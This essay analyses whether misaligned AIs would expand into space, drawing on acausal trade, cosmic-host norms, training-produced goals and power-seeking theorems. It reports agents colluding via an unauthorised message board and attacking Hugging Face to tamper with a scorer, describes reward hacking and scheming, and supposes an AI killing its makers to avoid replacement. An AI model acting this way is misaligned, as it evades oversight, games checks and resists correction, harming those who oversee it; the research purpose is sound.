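The idea of bargaining without contact starts from a game that Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C earns each of the other players $2, and answering D earns the player who chose it $5. Each player gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C. Whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by answering D. But the letter says the organiser chose the players because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. A player who answers C therefore has reason to expect that most of the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality".

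Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to two agents in parts of the universe that can never affect each other, so neither can send a message, check what the other has done or punish cheating. One cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where she lives. The other cares about art and interesting things, and her world has plenty of these but also a lot of suffering. Each can add 1 unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units by the other's. If both serve themselves, each ends up with 1, while if both serve the other, each ends up with 100.

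How much similarity they need is easy to work out. Let *a* be what an agent gives up by helping, *b* what the other's help is worth to her, and Δ how much more likely the other is to help if she helps than if she doesn't. Helping is better when

Δ × *b* > *a*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, Δ only has to exceed 0.01. Her choice is evidence of what someone who reasons as she does will choose, though it doesn't cause the other agent to help.

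A superintelligence might also model a distant AI in enough detail to predict its behavior, and make its help depend on the prediction. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, in a different region, wants certain stars left dark. The second AI makes paperclips in its own region only if it predicts that the first will leave some stars dark. If the first AI reasons that a good predictor would do this, it leaves some stars dark even though the two have never communicated. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

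Oesterheld thinks the universe, or a collection of many universes, is probably large enough to contain many suitable partners. He argues that all of them should try to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. In his view, an agent should help even those who can do nothing for her, because her choice is evidence of how agents who can help her will choose.

### What an AI could gain from a bargain

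An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would gain little from most of these bargains. If it gave up a billion stars by staying at home and Δ were 0.2, distant partners would have to give it more than five billion stars' worth of paperclips. In Oesterheld's example, each agent can do 100 times more for the other than for herself because she has nearly finished what she wants at home. A paperclip maximiser never gets close to finishing, so if it has the same technology as its partner, it can at best swap a star for a star, and its partner might not help. It would gain only from a partner with some special advantage, such as physical laws that allow far more paperclips.

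An AI that is satisfied with the resources near home loses almost nothing by not expanding into space, but it also has almost nothing to gain from bargaining with distant agents.

An AI could be given a goal that makes trading with distant AIs worthwhile. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggested building an AI that wants other AIs throughout the universe to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI can't make cookies in places it will never reach, but AIs there could make them with almost no effort, so it would have a reason to let them influence what it does at home. Human-level civilizations should find it hard to guess what the cookie is, while a superintelligence could narrow down the possibilities and make a septillion different files to be safe. Bostrom meant this as a fallback in case people failed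 to give an AI the right goal. The AI might then at least do what alien AIs wanted, and some of them might care about us.

His formula combines the two goals. If *U*₁ is what the AI achieves by its main goal and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, its total value is roughly

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + 0.1 × *U*₂)

Bostrom imagined an AI that controlled 10¹¹ galaxies and whose main goal turned out to be paperclips. He wrote that it would trade up to 10⁹ galaxies to get another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies. By his own formula, the correct figure is ten times smaller. Raising *U*₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the total by 1.001, so the AI should give up at most about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Under cautious assumptions about how friendly the alien AIs are, he expected humanity to receive a thousand galaxies, which the correction reduces to a hundred.

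Bostrom's AI has no reason to stay at home, because it values cookies in proportion to the galaxies it controls. It should seize as many galaxies as it can and then give a few away.

### Norms from a cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers what a new superintelligence might owe to those that already exist. The "cosmic host" is whoever's preferences prevail at the largest scale, which could be simulators, old superintelligences, civilizations that span galaxies, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because any of several independent possibilities would produce one, such as a simulation or an infinite universe. Its members could arrive at common norms by meeting, by turning out to want similar things, or by predicting one another as trading partners do.

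Bostrom doesn't claim to know what these norms are, but he writes that a good "cosmic citizen" would presumably be cooperative, respect the host's preferences and not insist too hard on its own. It might be free to use a certain share of its resources, but those norms would set the size of that share, perhaps with one vote per civilization or one vote per joule of free energy. An AI wholly loyal to the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

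A misaligned AI may have no moral reason to obey, so it would need to expect some advantage from doing so. Bostrom thinks superintelligences would presumably recognise such prudential reasons. He also thinks an AI's cooperativeness may depend on its decision theory and on how easily resources can satisfy its goals. He observes that people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI with the same preference would accept a modest, secure share, but a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent between the two and would prefer a 1 per cent chance of 101 galaxies.

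Bostrom adds that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty and may disappear when an agent learns more about its own situation. An AI might agree to share while it doesn't know how strong it will become, then see no advantage in sharing once it knows.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea of a cosmic host depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether different minds come to think alike. The last assumption matters most for norms about expansion, because if the host's members disagreed about whether to use the stars, a new AI would have no clear norm against using them.

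### Why bargains may give no weight to restraint

Many decision theorists reject the reasoning behind such bargains. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects, and its actions don't affect agents beyond its reach. In Oesterheld's two-agent example, a causal reasoner gains 1 by serving itself, whatever the other agent does, so it never helps.

Oesterheld argues that in some problems a causal reasoner would modify itself to stop reasoning causally, because other agents will later predict its choices and treat it accordingly. This gives it a reason to change only if the change affects those predictors. It cannot affect agents that no signal can ever reach, so it would have no reason to change for them. An AI that reasoned causally after training might keep doing so, and bargains with unreachable agents would then not influence it.

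A partner must also care about what happens in distant places. An AI that cares only about its own planet or its own reward would gain nothing from what others did billions of light-years away. Bostrom notes that the reverse is also true, since if every existing superintelligence wanted high reward for itself, a new AI that wanted the same for itself would be of little use to them.

For AIs that do bargain, the terms would probably favour expansion. Trading partners want resources used for their goals, and an AI that doesn't expand has little to offer them. By Oesterheld's rule, an AI would leave a star alone only if doing so added more to the weighted sum than using it. Suppose 99 of every 100 partners want stars to power computers, one wants them untouched, and all care equally strongly about every star. Using a star then adds 99 times as much as leaving it alone, so the AI should use them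 all.

Bostrom's host has a similar interest. He argues that it may want civilizations like ours to build superintelligence because only a local superintelligence could act for it in regions it may be unable to reach. If the new AI stayed on its planet, the host would still have no influence over nearly all of the region. Bostrom also lists delay in gathering resources as a possible but minor concern for the host. A host that wanted nature left untouched would be an exception, but one that wanted anything made from matter or energy would have reason to want the AI to launch probes.

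## An AI with the mixed goals that training produces

Each AI discussed so far has had a goal that fits in a sentence, but developers don't write goals into current systems. They train a large language model to predict text, then reward it for doing well on many kinds of task, from fixing software to answering questions politely. Training strengthens whatever inside the model led to the rewarded behaviour. A system made this way could end up with many partial, conflicting dispositions. Whether it would expand into space depends on which dispositions it has, how far ahead they lead it to plan, and what happens to them once it examines its own goals.

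### How training could produce several goals at once

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that would lead an AI to do equally well in training. A "fitness-seeker" wants to do well in training or to get something closely tied to it, such as a high score. A "schemer" has a different long-term aim and does well in training so it can pursue that aim later. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives, such as a liking for finished tasks, a wish to please users and a habit of running tests, that together produce the same behaviour.

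All three earn the same rewards, so which one training produces depends on which the learning process forms most easily. Redwood Research thinks a single goal may have an advantage over a kludge, because it applies everywhere and training strengthens it in more situations. A schemer also needs the ability to stop playing along when that no longer serves its aim, and this ability might fade because training never uses it.

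Training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Going to the corner had earned the same rewards in training as finding the cheese, so the rewards did not favour the goal the researchers wanted.

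*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It mainly proves that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid being shut down when it faces that choice in a new situation, but the agent could do this without leaving its planet.

Kokotajlo wrote his forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. He and two colleagues guessed how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3, an imagined system that can do the work of human research engineers.

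| Candidate goal | What the AI would want | Credences (Kokotajlo's first) |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | To follow the rules its developers wrote | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| Developers' intentions | To do what they meant, even where the rules differ | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| An unintended version of either | For example, to be honest in a loose sense that allows misleading statements | 70%, 40%, 50% |
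| Reinforcement | To score highly, whatever the score measures | 50%, 5%, 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful things | Things that went along with high scores, such as knowledge or resources | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Other | Goals from science fiction, moral reasoning or elsewhere | 50%, 90%, 50% |
| If-else compromise | One goal in some circumstances and another in the rest | 80%, 90%, 80% |
| Weighted compromise | Several goals at once, traded off against each other | 40%, 90%, 80% |

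The goals can occur together, so the credences add up to more than 100 per cent. The three forecasters disagreed most about a weighted compromise, but each thought an if-else compromise was at least 80 per cent likely.

Kokotajlo illustrates the two kinds of compromise with a company. Under an if-else compromise, the company pursues profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck around it. Under a weighted compromise, it would give part of its profits to disaster relief every year. Any disposition that favours expansion influences every decision in a weighted compromise, but in an if-else compromise it may have no influence until something triggers it.

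Kokotajlo adds that an agent's goals may be stable only within a normal range of circumstances. Outside that range it might act unpredictably but still very competently. Launching probes after the end of a civilization is very far outside an AI's training.

### Whether trained goals look far enough ahead

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether a trained system would care about anything after the "episode", the period over which an action's consequences can affect its training. An AI that cares about nothing after the episode has nothing to gain from other stars, because the nearest is 8.5 years away at half the speed of light and episodes are far shorter than that.

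Carlsmith's main reason to expect longer-lasting goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If a system has five minutes for a maths problem, it may learn to want the problem solved, and may still want this after the five minutes are up. A system trained to collect gold coins might come to want coins over all time, because it never had to choose between coins now and coins later. A system may also not measure time as people do. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks, it isn't clear how many days or years that limit would mean.

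Training might also make a goal longer-term because a system with a longer-term goal earns more reward. Suppose a system understands that it is in training and is curious about something irrelevant to its tasks. If it cares only about satisfying its curiosity today, it will neglect the tasks. But if it wants to satisfy its curiosity over many years, it has a reason to do the tasks well, so that developers don't change it first.

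On the other hand, training never directly rewards a concern for what happens after the episode, and it punishes that concern when it interferes with the task. In Carlsmith's example, a system with five minutes to solve a maths problem gets no reward if it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Developers can also offer the coin-collecting system a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it to take the coins now. This works best before the system understands that it is in training. After that, it might take the coins now to hide what it wants.

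Carlsmith also doubts that training can easily make a goal extend further into the future, because training works by tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. He compares this to making tiny changes to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any of them would make him care about the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can do in a system with many adjustable parts.

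Even a goal that lasts for centuries may have a limit. A system whose goal is to solve a maths problem has nothing left to do after solving it except check the answer. During training, an open-ended goal would have to compete with simpler habits that earn the same reward, and survive any penalty for wasting computation. But some of what developers train for, such as being helpful, has no natural end. A model that learns from human writing may also absorb human ambitions, many of which are open-ended too.

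### What present systems do for a good score

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended steps to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Most fitness-seekers would have little use for other stars, because they could be satisfied with few resources and many don't care what happens years from now.

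How far ahead a fitness-seeker looks depends on what exactly it wants. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor. An AI that cared only about the return on its current action could hardly take over the world, since it would have to do so in one step. An AI that cared about its reward for the whole episode might do so if the episode was long enough.

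A third type, the "influence-seeker", wants its own patterns of thought to keep shaping what AIs do. Redwood Research isn't sure this goal is ambitious enough to motivate a takeover, but the goal extends beyond the episode and might have no upper limit. An influence-seeker could be content to run forever on one computer, or it could want to fill the galaxy with as many copies of itself as possible. Redwood Research warns that developers who remove the fitness-seekers they notice may be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. The AIs most likely to get as far as a takeover may therefore be those with the longest-term goals.

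A case from July 2026 shows how far an AI might go to score well. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given many AI agents hacking exercises in separate closed environments. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

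The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". METR found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

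The agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they wrongly feared that the scorer would reject answers that had clearly come from cheating. They attacked another company partly to be surer that their answers would count, much as the AI that wants one sandwich might use the universe to check that it has made one. The incident is good evidence that a system with a small goal may go far outside its setting to achieve it, but poor evidence of ambitions that outlast the task, since the scorer no longer matters once it has given a score. The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so we can't tell from this what they would have done with more time.

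The agents also cooperated more than one would expect if they sought only their own scores. Redwood Research expects a pure reward-seeker to readily report another AI for a reward. Yet some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. They may have cared about the group, or thought they had little chance of a good score themselves.

### What tests of preferences can show

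Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models fit together. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. To reduce the effect of wording, they asked each question with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), chosen so that the formula

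P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

matched the models' choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter that random answers would produce. On open-ended questions, they chose the outcome they valued most a little over 60 per cent of the time.

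Several of their other results bear on expansion:

- **Amounts.** When Mazeika and colleagues varied how much of something a model would get, its value often closely followed *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the quantity. An AI that valued resources this way would have the kind of diminishing returns that still favours expansion.
- **Power.** Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave AIs more power without force, whatever the model's size. Most larger models strongly disliked outcomes that gave AIs power through force, but some did not.
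- **Copying.** Models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied, which is the kind of preference that could lead an AI to send out self-copying probes.
- **Change.** Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values.

These results are weaker evidence about expansion than they seem. A model that chooses a sentence about power might not act to get power. The logarithmic curve was also fitted only to the quantities tested, and a preference that levels off at much larger quantities could look the same over that range. For example, a model might value a thousand of something more than a hundred without valuing a billion stars more than one.

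*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether the preferences are coherent. It varies some of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues used by degree, so that the main reason for choosing one option gets steadily stronger or weaker. A coherent chooser should respond steadily to such changes. Results from 100 of these "ladders" cast doubt on whether the models do. They also suggest that small models may be more coherent than the large models that developers used to train them, so coherence may not simply increase with size. A model could therefore choose consistently among fixed statements without having a stable sense of how much each thing matters, which it would need to decide how many stars to take.

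### Whether a mixed AI must become a maximiser

Even if training produces a mixture, an AI able to rewrite itself may not leave the mixture as it found it. As an example, suppose training has given an AI five dispositions:

1. It wants a high score on whatever task it is doing.
2. It wants its makers to approve of it.
3. It likes learning new things.
4. It likes having spare resources, such as computing power.
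5. It dislikes making changes that nobody can undo, because its developers penalised it for deleting files.

Suppose the AI killed its makers anyway, because they were about to replace it with a system that scored better. None of its five dispositions is a wish to colonize space, and it has already overridden two of them.

According to the coherence argument, such an AI would come to act as if it were maximising something. Other agents can exploit circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver, and an AI clever enough to notice this would change its preferences to fit a single scale of value.

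Bostrom's doubt about this pressure applies here, since an AI that controls its planet may never meet anyone able to exploit it. It can also protect itself without ranking every option. Suppose the AI prefers a star's fuel plus a small moon to the fuel alone, but can't say whether leaving the star shining is better or worse than either. A trader offers it the shining star for the fuel and the moon, and it accepts because the star isn't worse. The trader then offers the fuel alone for the star, and it accepts again, so it has lost the moon and gained nothing. The AI can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. It would then refuse the second trade and keep the shining star, still without ranking the star against the fuel.

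Consistent preferences needn't favour expansion. An AI whose only goal was to launch as few probes as possible would be consistent and would not expand into space. Kokotajlo observes that the theory of maximising agents can describe almost any behaviour, but that in practice it leads people to imagine agents with long-term goals and no principles. The coherence argument gives an AI with mixed goals some reason to settle the conflicts between them, but no reason to settle them in favour of expansion.

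### One simple principle

The AI might replace its dispositions with a single principle that seems to explain them all. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes this as an agent coming to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI that began by liking curiosity and new tools might similarly conclude that it wants power over the world.

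The example AI could explain its dispositions in several ways.

| Principle | How it explains the dispositions | What the AI does about other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Understand as much as possible | Scores show understanding, resources pay for research, and irreversible changes destroy evidence | Expands, though it may leave many stars alone to study them |
| Have as much influence as possible | Approval, knowledge and resources all bring influence | Expands, visibly if it has no rivals |
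| Keep as many options open as possible | Knowledge and resources create options, and irreversible changes remove them | Expands, and may put out stars to save their fuel |
| Get the highest possible score | The other dispositions were ways to score well | Guards its scorer, and leaves home only to protect it |
| Do what its makers would have wanted | Scores and approval showed what they wanted | Depends on whether they wanted to settle space |

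Three of the five principles lead to expansion, which shows how expansion could follow from dispositions that have nothing to do with space. Even the dislike of irreversible changes leads to expansion if the AI treats it as a wish to keep options open, because burning stars use up fuel that can never be recovered. Three in five isn't a probability, though, because the list could have been longer and the principles may not be equally likely.

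Ngo doubts that an AI would simplify its values so far that it cared only about something like paperclips, because it would have to give up nearly everything it valued before, and he expects agents to resist that. He also thinks AIs may simplify their values less than people do, since neural networks have more room than brains to store complicated ones. He describes the opposite process too, in which values become narrower. If an AI learns to want resources, and later training offers it only money, it might come to want money itself. Such an AI would gain nothing from another star after its makers were dead, unless it could count the star as money.

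One commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that cares about three things would switch to caring about a fourth that sums them up, when it could use the fourth as a quick guide and still care about the original three. Ngo replied that the original values often give no clear answer in new cases, so an agent that keeps them ends up confused. If he is right, the pressure on an AI to simplify its values would be greatest when it considers space, because its old values were never meant for that. The example AI would have to decide whether it can still win the approval of makers who are dead, and whether visiting a star counts as changing it.

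### The strongest part that is never satisfied

Nearly all of the AI's resources might also end up going to one disposition, without the AI ever deciding that they should. Two of the example's dispositions take very few resources to satisfy once the AI is in charge, since it can give itself perfect scores and replay recordings of its makers' praise. Most of its resources are then available to whichever disposition can still use them, which in the example might be the liking for spare resources. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a single insatiable preference of this kind.

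Redwood Research describes how an ambitious goal could spread among an AI's copies. Most copies might want only a good score, but one might form an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task or because it began to reflect after noticing that nobody was scoring it any more. A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to spread that goal through shared memory and messages, while copies with short-term goals have less reason to resist. If the number of ambitious copies doubled every week, they could grow from one in a million to a majority in about 20 weeks. Redwood Research therefore doubts that an AI capable of taking over would still be a simple fitness-seeker.

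Whether the AI expands into space depends on which of its open-ended dispositions is strongest, and restraint could be one of them. If the AI dislikes taking a star apart more than it likes having the star's resources, it has the same reason to spare the next star, and it might leave them all alone. Its training is little help in predicting which disposition is stronger, because the AI may have learned how to weigh a deleted file against a faster server, but it has never faced a choice about a star.

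Reflection could also remove restraint by accident. Another suggestion in the comments on Ngo's post was that an agent would delete a preference that its other preferences always outweigh, because consulting it takes effort and never changes a decision. On Earth, the example AI might override its dislike of irreversible changes hundreds of times, starting with the killing of its makers, and then delete it as useless. Nothing would then restrain the AI when it reached other stars, where that preference might have prevailed. A careful AI would check for such cases before deleting anything.

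### A lasting compromise

The AI might also keep all five dispositions and look for plans that satisfy as many as possible. One such plan would be to expand quietly by sending small probes to every star in the galaxy. The probes would let it learn about the stars without changing them. They would also give it control of the stars' resources, which might be enough for an AI that likes to hold resources in reserve rather than use them.

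Two AIs with almost the same dispositions could fill the galaxy, one without any visible sign and the other by putting out its stars, if they measured resources differently. Suppose both regard taking a star apart as a harm equal to losing 1 per cent of the star. A star turns about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so an AI that counted mass would leave it shining. But a star like the Sun burns roughly a tenth of its hydrogen before it swells into a red giant, so an AI that counted fuel would take it apart to avoid the larger loss.

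If the compromise is of the if-else kind, with different goals operating in different situations, the AI might not expand at all. Its wish for a good score may operate only when someone has given it a task, and nobody is left to give it one. Its curiosity may have developed from answering questions, and might stop when the questions do. Such an AI could keep its machines running and do little else, because nothing around it resembles the situations in which it learned to act.

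A compromise that keeps an AI at home has to hold for a very long time, though. Suppose the AI has no settled preference between launching probes and staying, and each century there is a 1 per cent chance that it launches them. The chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and 99 per cent after 46,000 years. It can reverse a decision to stay at any time, but it can't recall self-copying probes once they have spread among the stars. An AI that disliked irreversible changes might prevent itself from launching, for example by building machines that would destroy any probe it tried to send. It would have to trust those machines to keep doing this for as long as there were stars to reach.

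## How common each kind of goal is

Some goals would lead an AI to expand to other stars and others would not, so the claim that nearly all misaligned AIs would expand depends on the proportion of each kind. But there are infinitely many possible goals of both kinds, so the proportion is undefined until someone chooses how to weight them. Whole numbers have the same problem. In the usual order, one in ten is a multiple of ten. If we instead alternate multiples of ten with the other numbers (10, 1, 20, 2, 30, 3 and so on), we never run out of either kind, and half the list is multiples of ten.

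The philosopher Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if an agent can care about which choice it makes, as well as about what follows, then each of its options is the single best one for infinitely many possible sets of desires. So infinitely many possible AIs would launch probes and infinitely many would refuse. "Most goals" has a definite meaning only relative to a measure over goals, a rule that gives each possible goal a weight. The rule could treat all outcomes alike, or it could give more weight to simple goals, goals that developers' rewards encourage, or goals that tend to spread.

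### Treating every outcome alike

For someone who knows nothing about an AI's goal, the natural choice is a symmetric measure, which favours no outcome over any other. Suppose that staying at home leads to one outcome, while expanding lets the AI choose among *n* others. Give each outcome a random value, drawn independently and from the same range. Every outcome then has the same chance of getting the highest value, so the AI prefers expansion with probability

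*n* / (*n* + 1)

which is 99 per cent for *n* = 99.

In space, *n* would be far larger than that. Even if an AI could reach only ten stars, and could only take each one apart or leave it alone, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. Only one of them leaves every star shining, so an AI with a randomly drawn goal would want to take apart at least one star with probability 1,023/1,024, or 99.9 per cent. On average, it would want to take apart five. Randomly drawn goals therefore lead to expansion that is visible.

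This result depends on the AI valuing each of the 1,024 outcomes separately. An AI that cares only about its home planet values all outcomes equally if the planet is the same in them. The symmetric measure gives such goals no weight, because independent random values are almost never exactly equal. The measure therefore excludes many of the AIs most likely to stay.

The answer changes if we assign the random values to states of the home planet instead. Suppose the AI can reach 1,000 such states using only resources at home, and ten more using resources from elsewhere. The probability that its favourite state requires expansion is then 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If distant resources make no new state possible, the probability is zero.

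### A theorem about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and always follows the best possible plan. A reward function lists how much reward each state gives. In outline, the proof has four steps:

1. Take two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that each outcome in the smaller set has a matching partner in the larger.
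2. Take any reward function that makes the smaller set the better destination.
3. Swap the rewards of the matching states. The larger set is now the better destination.
4. Every reward function that favours the smaller set therefore has a partner that favours the larger one. Among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards between states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

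This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. For example, suppose the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, and there is one outcome at home and two elsewhere. There are six ways to assign the rewards to the outcomes. The home outcome gets the 5 in two of them, so the other four favour expansion, which matches the two thirds that the formula gives for *n* = 2.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem mainly to agents that someone might switch off. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who turns the other way can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the game's own score. They conjecture from this that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

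The theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so it leaves out those that discount the future. A related result holds at any discount rate, but it requires a much closer match between the two sets of options, including when each reward arrives, so a star 8.5 years away doesn't match one that the AI already has.

The theorem also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real AI does. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed this assumption and found that power-seeking tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-maker, provided they are "retargetable". This roughly means that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. A trained AI might well fit this description, but whether it would tend to expand still depends on how likely each setting is.

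A move can also give an agent more power without being the best route to its goal. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)* gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the others. Expansion into space is a similar detour for an AI that already has what it needs at home.

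### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad, who distinguishes between a means being useful and agents pursuing it, also objects to counting outcomes at all. Thorstad replaces the state in which the agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers could make their agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Turner's group could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, but then the number of outcomes wouldn't tell us what the agent will prefer.

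Making up extra outcomes at home is less likely to reverse the result for space, because the AI would have the same extra outcomes at every other star. If one star system can be in *M* different states, ten systems can be in *M*¹⁰. But Thorstad's second point still applies, because an AI might regard most of those states as much the same, as an AI with a local goal does.

Gallow raises a different problem, which is whether the AI can choose what expansion leads to. The formula *n*/(*n* + 1) assumes that it can pick its favourite of the *n* outcomes. Gallow shows that an agent with random desires, making a single choice between two options, is equally likely to prefer either one, however many outcomes each could have. With more than two options, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected value of a gamble over many outcomes averages many random values, so it is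 usually close to the middle of the range, whereas a certain outcome can be very good.

The table shows how much this matters for random desires.

| What the AI chooses between | Chance that expansion is best |
|---|---|
| One outcome at home, or its pick of 99 elsewhere | 99% |
| One outcome at home, or one launch whose results it can't control | 50% |
| Its pick of 99 outcomes at home, or one known outcome elsewhere | 1% |
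| Its pick of ten outcomes at home, or one launch that could lead almost anywhere | 0.1% |

In the last row, the launch is worth almost exactly the average, so it wins only if all ten outcomes at home are below average. The chance of this is ½¹⁰, or one in 1,024, which is the lowest possible. Gallow proves that with *n* options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, as long as the agent can care about which one it chooses.

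Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose options that leave it more choices later. In his example, an agent sees a new prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It will almost certainly wait on the first day, because it would take the first prize only if it preferred that prize to every later one. Waiting to launch probes keeps open the choice of launching later but puts some distant galaxies out of reach, so this result doesn't settle whether an AI would launch soon.

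He adds that an agent that prefers to have more choices won't necessarily prefer to be safe. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires would usually play, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option. An AI could accept the dangers of expansion for the same reason.

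Gallow also points out that a cost, the term *C* in the gain-versus-cost test, is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that expansion costs a superintelligence almost nothing already assumes something about its desires. The energy for a probe is a tiny share of a star's output, but an AI might dislike launching probes regardless of the energy used. Tarsney similarly argues that an agent might like or dislike seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about the agent, the two are equally likely, so allowing for such preferences makes its behaviour harder to predict but gives no reason to expect less power-seeking.

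Tarsney shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what it will choose. His result assumes that a random agent's values favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of preferences, and aren't all equal. For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other path lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, which gives that outcome a 25 per cent chance.

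An agent that is easy to please, with nine perfect outcomes and one terrible one, should take the first path, which makes a perfect outcome certain, whereas the second gives it only an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and nine worthless ones, should take the second, which raises its chance of the perfect outcome from 11 per cent to 25 per cent. Similarly, if expanding into space makes both a disaster and an exceptional success more likely, easily pleased AIs will tend to stay on Earth and hard-to-please ones will tend to risk a launch. We can't work out from the symmetric measure how many AIs there are of each kind.

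Tarsney's results are more useful for agents that could get absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No agent would prefer another position to absolute power, and many would take large risks to get it. The AI in the visibility objection is close to having such power, because it has already defeated its makers. If it has no rivals and its copies stay loyal, expanding would extend its control to everything within reach. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are very good without more power. An AI that cares only about its own planet may already have all the power it can use.

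Finally, expansion may be very likely to give an AI a better outcome, but only a slightly better one. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* outcomes is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Suppose an AI can choose among 999 outcomes if it stays at home and a million if it can also expand. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that its favourite outcome requires expansion. But its best outcome is worth 0.999 on average if it stays at home and 0.999999 if it can expand. With values like these, nearly all AIs would prefer to expand if it were free of risk, but a small risk would keep many of them at home.

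### Giving simple goals more weight

A goal such as "as many paperclips as possible" seems more likely to occur than an arbitrary list of values for a million outcomes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* describes a way to build this idea into the weights. A theory ν about the world gets the weight

*w* = 2^(−*K*(ν))

where *K*(ν) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. If we apply the same rule to goals, every extra bit halves a goal's weight. Ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand, and *k* extra bits divide it by 2ᵏ.

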